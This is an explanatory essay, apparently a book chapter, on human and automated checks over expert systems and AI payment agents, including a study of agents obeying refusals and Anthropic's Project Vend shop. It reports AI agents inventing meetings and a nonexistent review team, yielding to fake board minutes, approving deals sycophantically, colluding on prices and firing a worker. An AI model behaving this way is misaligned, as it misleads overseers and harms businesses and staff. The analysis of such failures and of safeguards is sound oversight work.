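In July 1980 a plant manager told McDermott that R1 was less useful than it could be because it always completed incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building it. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete. For these, the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover parts as spares. R1's diagrams showed which orders were incomplete, but technicians could not build from the diagrams because they included parts nobody had ordered.

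McDermott and two colleagues changed R1 to process each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts added and once without the components that depended on them. The change took less than a month of one person's work. It also left the decision with the customer, who might have wanted a spare disk drive.

R1's designers had treated a missing part as a technical fault, while staff at the plant treated it as a question about what the customer wanted to buy. Digital sold the parts that R1 added, so it had a financial interest in how that question was answered. Neither McDermott nor Polit suggests that Digital used R1 to inflate orders, and delivering a machine without a power supply would have lost the company money and goodwill. But a seller could have inflated orders without making the machines work any worse.

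For example, circuit modules had an ideal order inside their boxes. If they did not fit in that order, R1 tried a slightly worse one and then a poor one, and added another box only if both failed. If Digital had deleted those two attempts, it would have sold more boxes. The supervisors would have had little reason to complain, since the diagrams would have been correct and the machines would have run well.

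An upgrade to a machine the customer already owns is harder to judge. Neither McDermott nor Polit describes R1 handling such add-on orders, and its design in 1980 did not suit them. The program started each job with an empty memory and loaded only the components on that order, so it had no record of what was already installed. Suppose a customer has three disk drives on a controller that can run eight, and orders a fourth drive. Working from the order alone, R1 would treat the controller as missing and add a second one.

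The seller's software needs an accurate record of the installed machine. If the record is out of date, the customer may unknowingly pay for parts she does not need. Plants that asked customers before adding parts gave some protection, but only to customers who knew the machine well enough to tell whether the advice was right.

Digital later used XSEL, another program that began at Carnegie Mellon, to help sales representatives choose a processor, memory, software and devices to suit the customer. XSEL then passed the selection to R1, which filled in the cabinets and cables. An engineer can check whether a machine needs another cable, but how much memory it needs depends on a forecast of the customer's work, and the seller earns more if the forecast is high.

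A customer can protect herself by asking for a separate list of everything the software added, with the price and reason for each item. For a power supply or a cable, the reason would be easy to give from R1's rules. To judge whether she needs more memory or a faster processor, she would need figures on how heavily she uses her current machine, and preferably advice from someone who does not sell computers.

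### Unusual charges at American Express

American Express fully deployed the Authorizer's Assistant in 1988 for its personal and gold cards in the United States. It handled charges that the company's main authorisation system had referred for a closer look. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) explains that the program resolved some of these charges automatically and sent the rest to a human authoriser with advice and a recommendation. The authoriser made the decision in those cases, so people saw only the charges that both programs had referred.

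It made sense to keep people for the harder cases because the software could not draw conclusions from the name of a shop or restaurant, as an authoriser might. It also could not make allowances for a cardholder whose wife had just given birth prematurely. An authoriser could consider such an explanation, but the cardholder had no one to give it to when the program settled a charge alone.

American Express began with a pilot meant to prove that artificial intelligence had a place in the company and to develop expertise in authorising credit. Managers paid for the full system once the pilot had made the business case. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, later reported that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorisers and that estimates of its savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. Those figures may well be right, but they do not show how often the system wrongly approved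 or refused a charge.

American Express would learn of a bad approval when the cardholder failed to pay. A wrong refusal is harder to detect because the customer may use another card. A company can measure wrong refusals by approving a small random sample of the charges its rules would refuse. If American Express had approved 200 such charges of $100 each and 190 of the cardholders had paid, it would have lost $1,000 in unpaid bills and learned that its rules were far too strict.

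### Repairing the rules

When a supervisor at Digital reported a fault in R1, an engineer checked whether the diagram was wrong and looked for the cause. Different staff then corrected component descriptions, changed rules or dealt with data entry mistakes. McDermott had developed the method for changing rules while building the program. He found the rule behind the bad decision, then asked an expert what he would have done instead and how he would have known to do it. When R1 already had the fact the expert relied on, McDermott could copy the faulty rule and add a condition. More often R1 lacked the information, so he also had to write rules to gather it.

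John McDermott, who developed R1, needed to see its mistakes because the experts could not list their exceptions in advance. They assured him they had told him everything, then looked at R1's output and asked how it could have done such a thing. The conditions they had left out usually seemed obvious once they explained them.

Written rules also let people question a particular decision. If the program had added a power supply to an order, someone could find the rule responsible and read its conditions. However, people cannot predict what the whole program will do from one rule, since another may override it. The set of rules also grew with almost every exception that Digital discovered.

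| Date | Number of rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | After months of corrections by experts |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten it |
| December 1980 | about 850 | It could also handle incomplete orders, special requirements and floor plans |
| Around 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own staff took over the upkeep |
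| 1984 | 2,500 | It configured every VAX-11 model made in the United States |

Developing R1 until it passed its acceptance test had taken less than a year of one person's work. Digital then planned a group of 12 to look after it, including five to work on the program itself, who each needed about three months to learn the programming language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because one that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. Digital eventually set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train enough people for its various systems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* cites a 1987 paper about XCON by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen on "coping with the problems of a very large rulebase".

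American Express seems to have spent less on maintenance than Digital. According to BizRules, a blog about business-rule software, the Authorizer's Assistant covered all American Express cards in the United States and abroad after 13 years of continuous use, and only five people maintained it. That figure comes from the vendor, which had an interest in making maintenance look cheap. But the difference is plausible, since a new disk drive could require new component data and rules, whereas credit policy does not have to change with every product a shop sells.

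## Payment agents in company finance departments

American Express's credit program decided whether to approve charges by following rules that its staff could read one at a time. The AI agents that companies now use to pay suppliers work more like a new clerk. Microsoft's agent, for instance, moves through the screens of an accounting program and uses the captions, tooltips and error messages to choose its next step. Software companies sell such agents for accounts payable, the work of receiving, checking and paying suppliers' bills, and many of the performance figures come from these same companies.

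### From the supplier's email to the bank

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices. An employee called the agent supervisor looks at each email before the agent continues. The agent then extracts the text, searches for the supplier in the company's records and uses past invoices to suggest which account each line belongs to. It puts the result in a draft, with an explanation of its entries, for the supervisor to correct. After the draft becomes a purchase invoice, someone still has to approve it and post it to the accounts.

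If the supplier is new, the supervisor can tell the agent to create a record for it. The record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, which gives staff time to phone the supplier's finance department and confirm the bank account. However, the supervisor who asked for the record can also unblock it, so a company that wants a second person involved has to arrange that itself.

Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, has an agent that starts where Microsoft's stops, grouping approved invoices into batches for payment. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, such an agent can validate an invoice, confirm that its approvals are complete, check when payment is due and look for an early-payment discount. A person "or a separate system" must approve the release before any money moves.

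No single product covers every row of the table below, but together they show where people still act.

| Stage | What an agent can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Imports it from the mailbox | Looks at the email, unless users have chosen to skip this |
| The company identifies the supplier | Searches the records and can create a new one | Confirms and unblocks a new supplier |
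| Staff enter the invoice | Drafts the amounts and accounts | Corrects the draft |
| The company accepts the bill | Points out unusual changes | Approves or rejects the bill |
| Staff prepare a batch | Selects and groups approved invoices | Deals with cases the agent sets aside |
| The company releases the money | Sends the payment after approval | Approves the batch, unless a separate system does |

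Some companies are already testing agents on the last stage. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, October 2026) reports on a trial by the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust, whose agents start and complete payments for approved invoices through the suppliers' own payment websites.

Microsoft plans to make some of the supervisor's steps in Payables Agent optional, and its descriptions of the current rules don't quite agree. According to the overview, whether a supervisor reviews a draft depends on the settings and the agent's confidence. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, a human must always approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and the agent never posts an invoice by itself. The agent can process up to 500 invoices a day, which would take a supervisor more than eight hours to review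 at one minute per draft.

The overview also says the agent cannot match purchase orders or detect anomalies, but the first limitation seems to be out of date. Microsoft scheduled a preview of the three-way match for January 2026, and Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 supports it. A company should check which version it has, because without the match the agent will draft invoices for goods that nobody ordered.

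A less obvious risk is that the agent can respond to error messages. If the accounting program rejects an entry, the agent can read the message and change the entry. The Veterans Administration's program should have rejected incomplete data when clerks left out code 77, but that safeguard may fail with an agent. If a tax code is missing, a clerk may ask the supplier for it, whereas an agent may enter a plausible code that the program accepts, and the error then looks like a valid record.

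### One approval for 171 payments

Coupa (2026) announced that its batch agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches in its first five weeks of live use, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The average batch had about 171 payments totaling $1.4 million, or about $8,400 per payment. *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams* (Bacudo, 2026) attributes all 14 batches to one customer, though Coupa's wording does not make this clear.

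Coupa did not say who approved the batches. The remark about a person or a separate system came from PYMNTS. The choice of approver matters because a bank's fraud filter, which has its own data on the receiving accounts, could stop payments that the agent got wrong. A program that releases any batch in the correct format would add almost no protection, and nobody would then look at a payment after the invoice was approved and before the money left.

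A person approving a batch of about 170 payments would need nearly six hours to spend two minutes on each. If she gives the whole batch ten minutes, she has about three and a half seconds per payment. In ten minutes she could compare the total with the approved invoices, read the largest payments and look at any supplier that is new or has changed its bank account. She would probably notice an $84,000 payment that should have been $8,400. She would be unlikely to notice the right amount going to the wrong account, because the total would still be correct. If she checked 20 payments at random, she would have only a 12 per cent chance of including the bad one.

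There is a good argument that the person who approves a batch of payments need not repeat the earlier checks. Weel's *What is Batch Payments*, a help page from another payment-software company, explains that its customers approve the invoice to confirm that the expense is valid, then approve the batch to confirm that the company is ready to send the money. The batch approver mainly needs to know that the company has enough cash and that every payment belongs to an approved invoice. This works if someone examined the invoices, but it works badly if the invoice approver and the payment team each relied on the other to catch mistakes.

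Payment software can make careless approval easy. U.S. Bank's *Approve Batch*, a page from an online demonstration, describes requiring one or more approvals as the best protection against fraud. It then gives users a hint: "Click Select All, then click Approve." The hint may only be meant to speed up the demonstration, but a tired manager can approve real payments the same way.

Approval limits help if the company applies them to the right amount. When payments are batched, the way the agent groups them can determine who sees them. If the finance chief must approve any batch above $500,000, an agent could split $1.44 million into three batches of $480,000, and none would need her approval. Yale's finance director split her orders on purpose, but an agent might split batches because small ones clear faster. SAP lets companies set thresholds for both single payments and batches, but someone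 would still have to add up the day's batches to detect the splitting.

Coupa also said that one company spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week. At $40 an hour, $2,000 pays for 50 hours of work. If this was the customer with the 14 batches, it made about 480 payments a week, so its staff had been spending around six minutes on each. They presumably spent some of that time typing and sorting and some noticing problems, so the value of the saving depends on how well the agent catches the problems staff would have noticed.

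### Errors and unreviewed payments

Coupa's announcement does not report how many payments were wrong, how many batches approvers rejected or how many payments went out without a person's approval. PYMNTS cautioned that Coupa's efficiency figures are self-reported and may not hold for every customer. The PYMNTS research arm found that 70 per cent of firms use at least one AI tool to manage some part of their cash flow, but a firm can use such a tool without letting software release a payment.

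Lombardo (2026), Coupa's head of product, claims in *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here* that the company's document processing achieves "over 96% accuracy" in invoice work. He doesn't define accuracy, and the definition makes a large difference. If 96 per cent of invoices are entirely right, about 96 of the 2,395 would contain a mistake. If 96 per cent of individual entries are right and an invoice has ten of them, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent, assuming that errors are independent. About a third of the invoices would then have at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless or easy to correct, but a buyer should ask which definition the figure uses.

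Microsoft compared its agent's work with that of human reviewers on hundreds of invoice scenarios but gives no error rate in its FAQ. The company warns that the agent can suggest the wrong accounts and suppliers, and it tells users to review every draft.

Bad payments can be rare. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* reported that the US Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion federal payments in the 2026 fiscal year and returned about 13,500, worth $175 million, that would have gone to ineligible people, many of them dead. At that rate of about one in 81,000, someone who approved Coupa's 14 batches every five weeks would meet a bad payment about once in three years.

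Companies may well have more bad payments than the Treasury's figure suggests, because it covers only those that screening caught and comes from a very different kind of payment. Still, few people would read the 476th batch carefully after 475 good ones. The Treasury's result also suggests that software is better at checks such as whether a payee has died, which an approver cannot tell from a list of names and amounts.

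A finance department can measure its own errors by mixing a few deliberately wrong invoices into the real ones, with a block at the bank so that none of the wrong ones are paid. If the agent stops 40 of 50 planted invoices and the human approvers stop only one of the other ten, the department's approval step is mostly a formality.

### How much authority to give

ApprovalMax, whose software manages bill approvals for more than 20,000 organisations, gives its agent much less to do than Coupa does. The Paypers reported that the agent cannot approve, reject or change a bill. It compares each new bill with earlier ones from the same supplier and shows the approver any unusual change in the amount, timing, currency or account. Dan Schonfeld, the company's finance chief, argued that approvers usually have the authority to reject a bill but lack the information they need, which is in another system.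 He said the person who approved a payment remains accountable if it turns out to be wrong.

ApprovalMax's customers wanted AI to inform approvals but never to be recorded as the approver. They also said they would not trust a warning unless they could see the reasons for it. This design is the most cautious and probably the easiest to defend to an auditor, but approvers may come to treat the absence of a warning as permission. The software has no history to compare a new supplier's bills with, and a supplier that has overcharged by 10 per cent since its first bill will look normal.

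Microsoft's agent does more of the clerical work but leaves approval to people, while Tipalti lets each customer decide which activities its agent performs alone and which need human approval. Tipalti's announcement, published by PYMNTS as *Tipalti Advances Agentic AI with New AP Agent to Bring Greater Autonomy*, describes one agent that connects invoice capture, approval, payment and reconciliation. Customers can extend its authority "as confidence in the agent grows". The agent passes exceptions to people and uses their corrections in later work.

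Starting small is reasonable, but three months without a reported mistake may mean either that the agent is good or that the team has stopped checking. Tipalti's customers would do better to set a test before each extension of the agent's role, such as finding no errors in a random sample of 300 payments. Correcting the agent after the sample complicates this, because the corrections may change its error rate.

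Jake Shuster, the finance chief of Garner Health, said in CFO Upside that Claude generates much of the company's work on bank reconciliations, month-end accounts and forecasts. Garner has nearly 750 people, four of them in accounting. Shuster said the team still needs the expertise "to understand what good looks like". That is true, but a team of four also has little room to separate the people who configure an agent from those who check it, and few people to cover when someone is ill.

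Others would require human review only for certain types of payment. Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice software, told PYMNTS that routine supplier payments can go through automatically while people review those that are large or involve unusual countries. An ITWeb article for the Microsoft reseller Braintree advises requiring a second approval for invoices above a set value or from riskier suppliers, and leaving tax questions, large write-offs and dealings with related parties entirely to people. Both companies have software or consulting to sell, but their views are fairly close to those of finance chiefs who would have to explain a bad payment.

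### Dividing duties between agents and people

Payouts.com sells a set of AI agents that combines several separate finance duties. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, the agents can add suppliers, process their invoices, match the invoices with purchase orders, send payments and reconcile the records. They request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. If a forged invoice led the software to add a false supplier, the same software might then pay that supplier and reconcile the records. A company can prevent this by giving each agent access to only one of these jobs, so that the agent that adds suppliers cannot send money.

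The company has to enforce this separation through system permissions. An instruction telling an agent not to approve its own requests is much weaker, because the agent may misread it or a forged invoice may contain text that overrides it. As Paqvalén of Aptitude told CFO Upside, controls belong in the accounting process and should not be "left to a prompt".

Microsoft gives its agent a separate user identity, so the log distinguishes the agent's actions from an employee's, and administrators decide what the agent can see and change. Configuring the agent also requires a specific permission. Coupa instead gives outside AI tools that connect to its software, such as Microsoft Copilot, the permissions of the employee using them. This stops a junior clerk's assistant from doing what the clerk cannot, but a manager's assistant may get far more access than it needs. If two managers must approve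 a payment and both leave the decision to the same assistant, the log shows two approvals, but the second is not an independent check.

A payment agent's log may be deleted before an audit. Microsoft stores the Payables Agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, to help with support requests. The draft invoice is kept as long as the purchase invoice, and a timeline shows the agent's steps. An external auditor who arrives months later could therefore see what the agent entered and the reasons displayed with it, but might not see the full input unless the company had kept its own copy.

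Spending caps limit the damage when permissions fail. PYMNTS lists them among the safeguards that are becoming essential, along with the ability to withdraw an agent's access instantly. A company needs a daily cap, and preferably a cap per supplier, as well as a cap on each payment, because an agent limited to $5,000 at a time can still lose $5 million in 1,000 payments. ITWeb recommends that staff test an agent's emergency stop, which halts all its tasks, before they need it.

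Even with all this, an agent could obtain approval for one payment and send another. PYMNTS reported that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Suppose a manager approves $8,400 for a pump supplier. The approval system calculates a code from the amount, the supplier's name and the account number, using a secret key that the agent cannot read. Just before the money leaves, the payment system calculates the code again and refuses to pay if the result differs, as it would if even one digit of the account number had changed. In a batch of 171 payments, the code has to cover every line, since an agent could otherwise swap two account numbers without changing the total.

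Card companies are building similar records for purchases by agents. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-resistant record of what a person authorised before the agent acts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol links an approved agent to the payment details it uses, so a merchant can check both.

Tying approval to exact details guarantees that the company pays what the manager approved, even if a fraudster supplied the details. An email that appears to come from the pump supplier might ask the company to use a new bank account. If staff update the record before the manager sees the payment, the codes will match and the fraudster will receive $8,400. TechTarget's *8 tips to improve cybersecurity for accounting* recommends confirming such changes through an independent channel, for example by calling a number the company already had. The call could expose this fraud, which stronger cryptography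 would not prevent.

### Testing whether agents obey approvals and refusals

All of these arrangements assume that an agent acts on an approval and stops after a refusal. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested this assumption with three language models: GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model handled 100 cases in a simulated shop, such as cancelling an order, exchanging an item or changing an address. The researchers ran every case twice from the same starting point, once with the action approved and once with it refused. They checked the shop's records to see what had happened, so an agent could not pass merely by claiming to have finished.

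| Model | Approved actions completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Some of the seven incomplete cases were plain mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the user had already approved. In another of the seven, it stopped to ask for confirmation because the price of an exchange had changed, as a careful employee might. Failing to make an approved payment is less dangerous than ignoring a refusal, but the supplier may charge a late fee or resend the invoice, and the company may then pay twice.

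The results on refusals are encouraging, especially as the models also respected all 72 refusals in a smaller test that added pressure such as an urgent deadline. By the researchers' calculation, a model that ignored no refusals in 100 cases could still ignore up to 3.7 per cent of refusals. At that upper limit, a company that refuses 200 payments a year would see about seven go out anyway. The tasks involved retail, not invoices, and the researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble. They do not claim to know how often such failures happen in real use.

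The software around the models did worse. Developers usually run an agent inside a framework, a program that holds an action until someone approves it and then resumes the work. When the researchers approved two cancellations in a single reply, Google's framework carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with every model. Another framework, CrewAI, left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after a pause, but carried out none that were refused. Repairing how it resumed work fixed all 336.

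Tests with simulated bank transfers produced the most worrying results for a finance department. In one set, the user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the framework, Agno, still sent the transfer in all four cases with each model. In another set, the user cancelled an approved transfer and approved a different one. Agno sent the old transfer before it processed the cancellation, again in all four cases with each model. A manager who cancels an approved payment after learning that the supplier's email has been hacked might still lose the money. The payment system should therefore check the balance and the current status of the approval at the moment of payment.

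Deng and colleagues also examined publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting programs into automatic sequences. Of the 59 they could compare, four carried out the protected action after the user chose Reject. Three never checked which button the user had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path but then recorded the item's status as "Approved".

In accounts payable, that last fault could send a rejected invoice into the next payment batch, because a batch agent would process the approval as complete. The manager who rejected it would have no reason to look again. Staff can test for this by submitting a one-dollar invoice, rejecting it and checking the bank file a week later for the payment.

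## An AI manager approving an AI shopkeeper's spending

Finance departments that let an AI agent prepare payments usually have a person, or at least a separate system, approve them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave the approver's job to a second AI agent at a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems by having them run businesses.

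### The first month, with one agent in charge

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a post from June 2025, describes the first phase. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. It decided what to stock and when to reorder, set checkout prices, and talked on Slack with customers, almost all of whom were Anthropic employees. It could give discounts or free items without asking anyone.

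Claudius had less freedom to buy stock than to set selling prices, which nobody had to approve. Its emailed orders to wholesalers actually went to Andon Labs, which supplied the goods. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so a person could stop any purchase.

The shop lost money, largely because of its prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. Checking the purchase would probably not have prevented this, because customers wanted the cubes, and the order, delivery and bill could all have matched.

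Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and some then used the codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

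On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never taken place. Anyone reconstructing those two days from the agent's notes would have got them wrong. For a reliable audit trail, a company needs records that the agent cannot write, such as the checkout's sales log and the bank statement.

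### Eight approvals for every refusal

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It also gave Claudius an AI manager, a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (December 2025) says Cash was there partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. The two agents talked in their own Slack channel.

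Cash's messages sounded strict. In one, Cash announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin below 50 per cent, so a shirt that cost the shop $15 would have to sell for at least $30. In the same message, Cash said the shop was $12,287.25 short of its revenue target, but the figures it gave, a target of $15,000 and revenue of $2,649.20, differ by $12,350.80.

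Cash refused more than 100 requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 per cent. That rate would be reasonable if nearly all of Claudius's requests were sensible, but its earlier record makes that unlikely. Anthropic did not report how many of the approvals were mistakes, though it could have estimated this by having a person judge a random sample.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than discounts. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $6 on a $30 shirt and ten full refunds, at a total cost of $900. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the total would rise to $1,020.

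The business improved as the phase went on, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of the chief executive. The figures can't show whether the chief executive helped or hurt, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for deals.

### Procedures that brought in outside facts

Anthropic gave more of the credit to a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer who asked for it. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. To address earlier mistakes, a new inventory system always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and new payment links let it collect the customer's money before it placed an order.

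These measures probably worked better than the manager because they gave Claudius facts from outside the model, such as a supplier's price, which stays the same however friendly the customer is. The manager, Cash, could only add another judgement from a model with the same tendency to please.

A third agent, Clothius, did better than Cash. It designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic thought the clear separation of roles helped. Clothius did not check Claudius's work, so this was division of labour rather than segregation of duties.

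### Two copies of one model

Anthropic wrote that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it found unsurprising because both used the same underlying model. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

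Most human shop managers would not have known about that law either, so the onion episode is weak evidence of a flaw peculiar to copies of one model. A human manager might still have questioned whether a snack shop should bet on vegetable prices. The agents' private conversations are stronger evidence. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. An approver is supposed to interrupt that kind of enthusiasm, but this one added to it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same tendency in a deployment with an AI chief executive and two agents under it. Their language was most extravagant when they wrote to each other.

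The problem was that the chief executive refused too rarely, not that the lower agents disobeyed it. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw them overrule or sidestep its decisions, which fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that agents respect refusals.

A manager that shares the shopkeeper's weaknesses can approve many more bad deals than one that doesn't. Suppose a shopkeeper proposes 100 bad deals. A manager whose mistakes are independent of the shopkeeper's, and who misses 10 per cent of bad deals, would approve ten. If half of the deals exploit a weakness both agents have, such as giving in to a customer with a sad story, the manager approves all 50 of those and misses 10 per cent of the rest, so 55 go through. Adding a second independent manager would cut the ten bad deals to one, but adding a second copy of the flawed manager would only cut the 55 to about 51.

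Project Vend does not show how many of Cash's bad approvals came from weaknesses it shared with the shopkeeper. To measure this, Anthropic could give the 900 or so requests that Cash ruled on to a person and to another company's model, then compare their decisions with Cash's. Cash may also have approved bad requests because it lacked information. Even a careful person may approve an undeserved refund if they know the customer's story only from the shopkeeper.

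### Reporters against the chief executive

Late in 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop both with and without the manager. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase without asking, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. It could have spent almost all of its money in twelve such purchases.

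The reporters did most of their damage through the selling prices, as Anthropic's staff had. One made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero (FlowingData, 2025). According to the Journal's article, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The console costs several times $80, so the spending limit evidently did not prevent the purchase.

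Adding Cash did not solve this. By the Journal's account, a reporter produced a fake document and fake minutes in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's power to approve things. Cash discussed them with Claudius, then accepted the decision, and everything was free again. A human manager would have phoned a board member. The company could have kept Cash's authority in system permissions that no message or document could change.

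Anthropic had seen a milder version of this in its own office. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". After the name changed again, to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the job back from him.

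### Making the approver more independent

A company could reply that Anthropic simply chose a poor manager, and that different instructions, a different model or fixed rules would make the second check independent. Some evidence supports each of these.

Anthropic used firmer prompts to reduce both the unwise discounts and the nightly rambling, and Andon Labs found that reminding an agent about profit could counteract a stream of greedy requests. But customers can write to the agent too. Andon Labs' reminders and the Journal's fake minutes both reached the agents as text, and the agents had no reliable way to tell which to obey.

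A different model would presumably have different blind spots, but it may share the weakness that matters most to a shop, which is being too eager to please. Andon Labs used six models in its vending machines, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and described all its agents as very sycophantic. Both companies blamed training that teaches models to be helpful assistants. If most developers train their models that way, using a competitor's model as the manager will not remove the weakness.

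Models from different makers can also cooperate when they shouldn't. In an Andon Labs simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a year and could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. All three could gain from higher prices, so the result is weak evidence of how an approver with nothing to gain from a refund would behave.

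Fixed rules have the best record when something other than the agent enforces them. During one "Happy Hour", an Andon Labs agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. A checkout that rejects any price below cost would have stopped that sale. It might not have stopped the agent from selling a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then letting him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Each rule covers only what its designer thought of, so a shop also needs a weekly cap on refunds and credits, with a person deciding on anything above it.

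Andon Labs already required a person to complete each purchase. Some users created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No one bought the computers, because the order still had to go through a person.

Anyone checking these rules should inspect the software itself rather than ask the agent. When an Andon Labs founder asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team in which at least two people reviewed every change. It gave four names when asked for them. The team did not exist, but an auditor who relied on interviews might have recorded a sound segregation of duties.

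### What a snack shop can tell a finance department

Anthropic's employees were friendly, but many spent months trying to trick the agents, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each site. An ordinary shop would face fewer attempts. But these customers were trying to get snacks and metal cubes, often in front of their colleagues. A fraudster trying to get a company to pay a forged $84,000 invoice would work harder and keep quiet afterwards.

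The sums were also small. Andon Labs' seven machines had taken in a little over $14,000 by August 2025, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. Those models are now old, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had improved so much that he didn't think humans could "do much better". He has an obvious interest in that being true, and his company's more ambitious shops have struggled.

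The founders of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that uses Claude. They told Observer in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they cared more about learning what such agents could handle than about making money. By spring the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that meant sales, the estimate was too low, because after rent and wages for two full-time workers at $20 an hour, only about $20 a day would be left to pay for the goods. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by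 SFGate, still described the shop as "losing money fast".

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. By early May it had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The eggs would have passed a three-way match, but the baristas noticed the mistake because they had to cook them. They later put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

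Luna's mistakes could affect people's jobs as well as the shop's money. In August 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the staff policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Andon Labs remains the legal employer, and its staff arrange the workers' pay if Luna cancels a shift.

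## An AI tool that picked US veterans' contracts for cancellation

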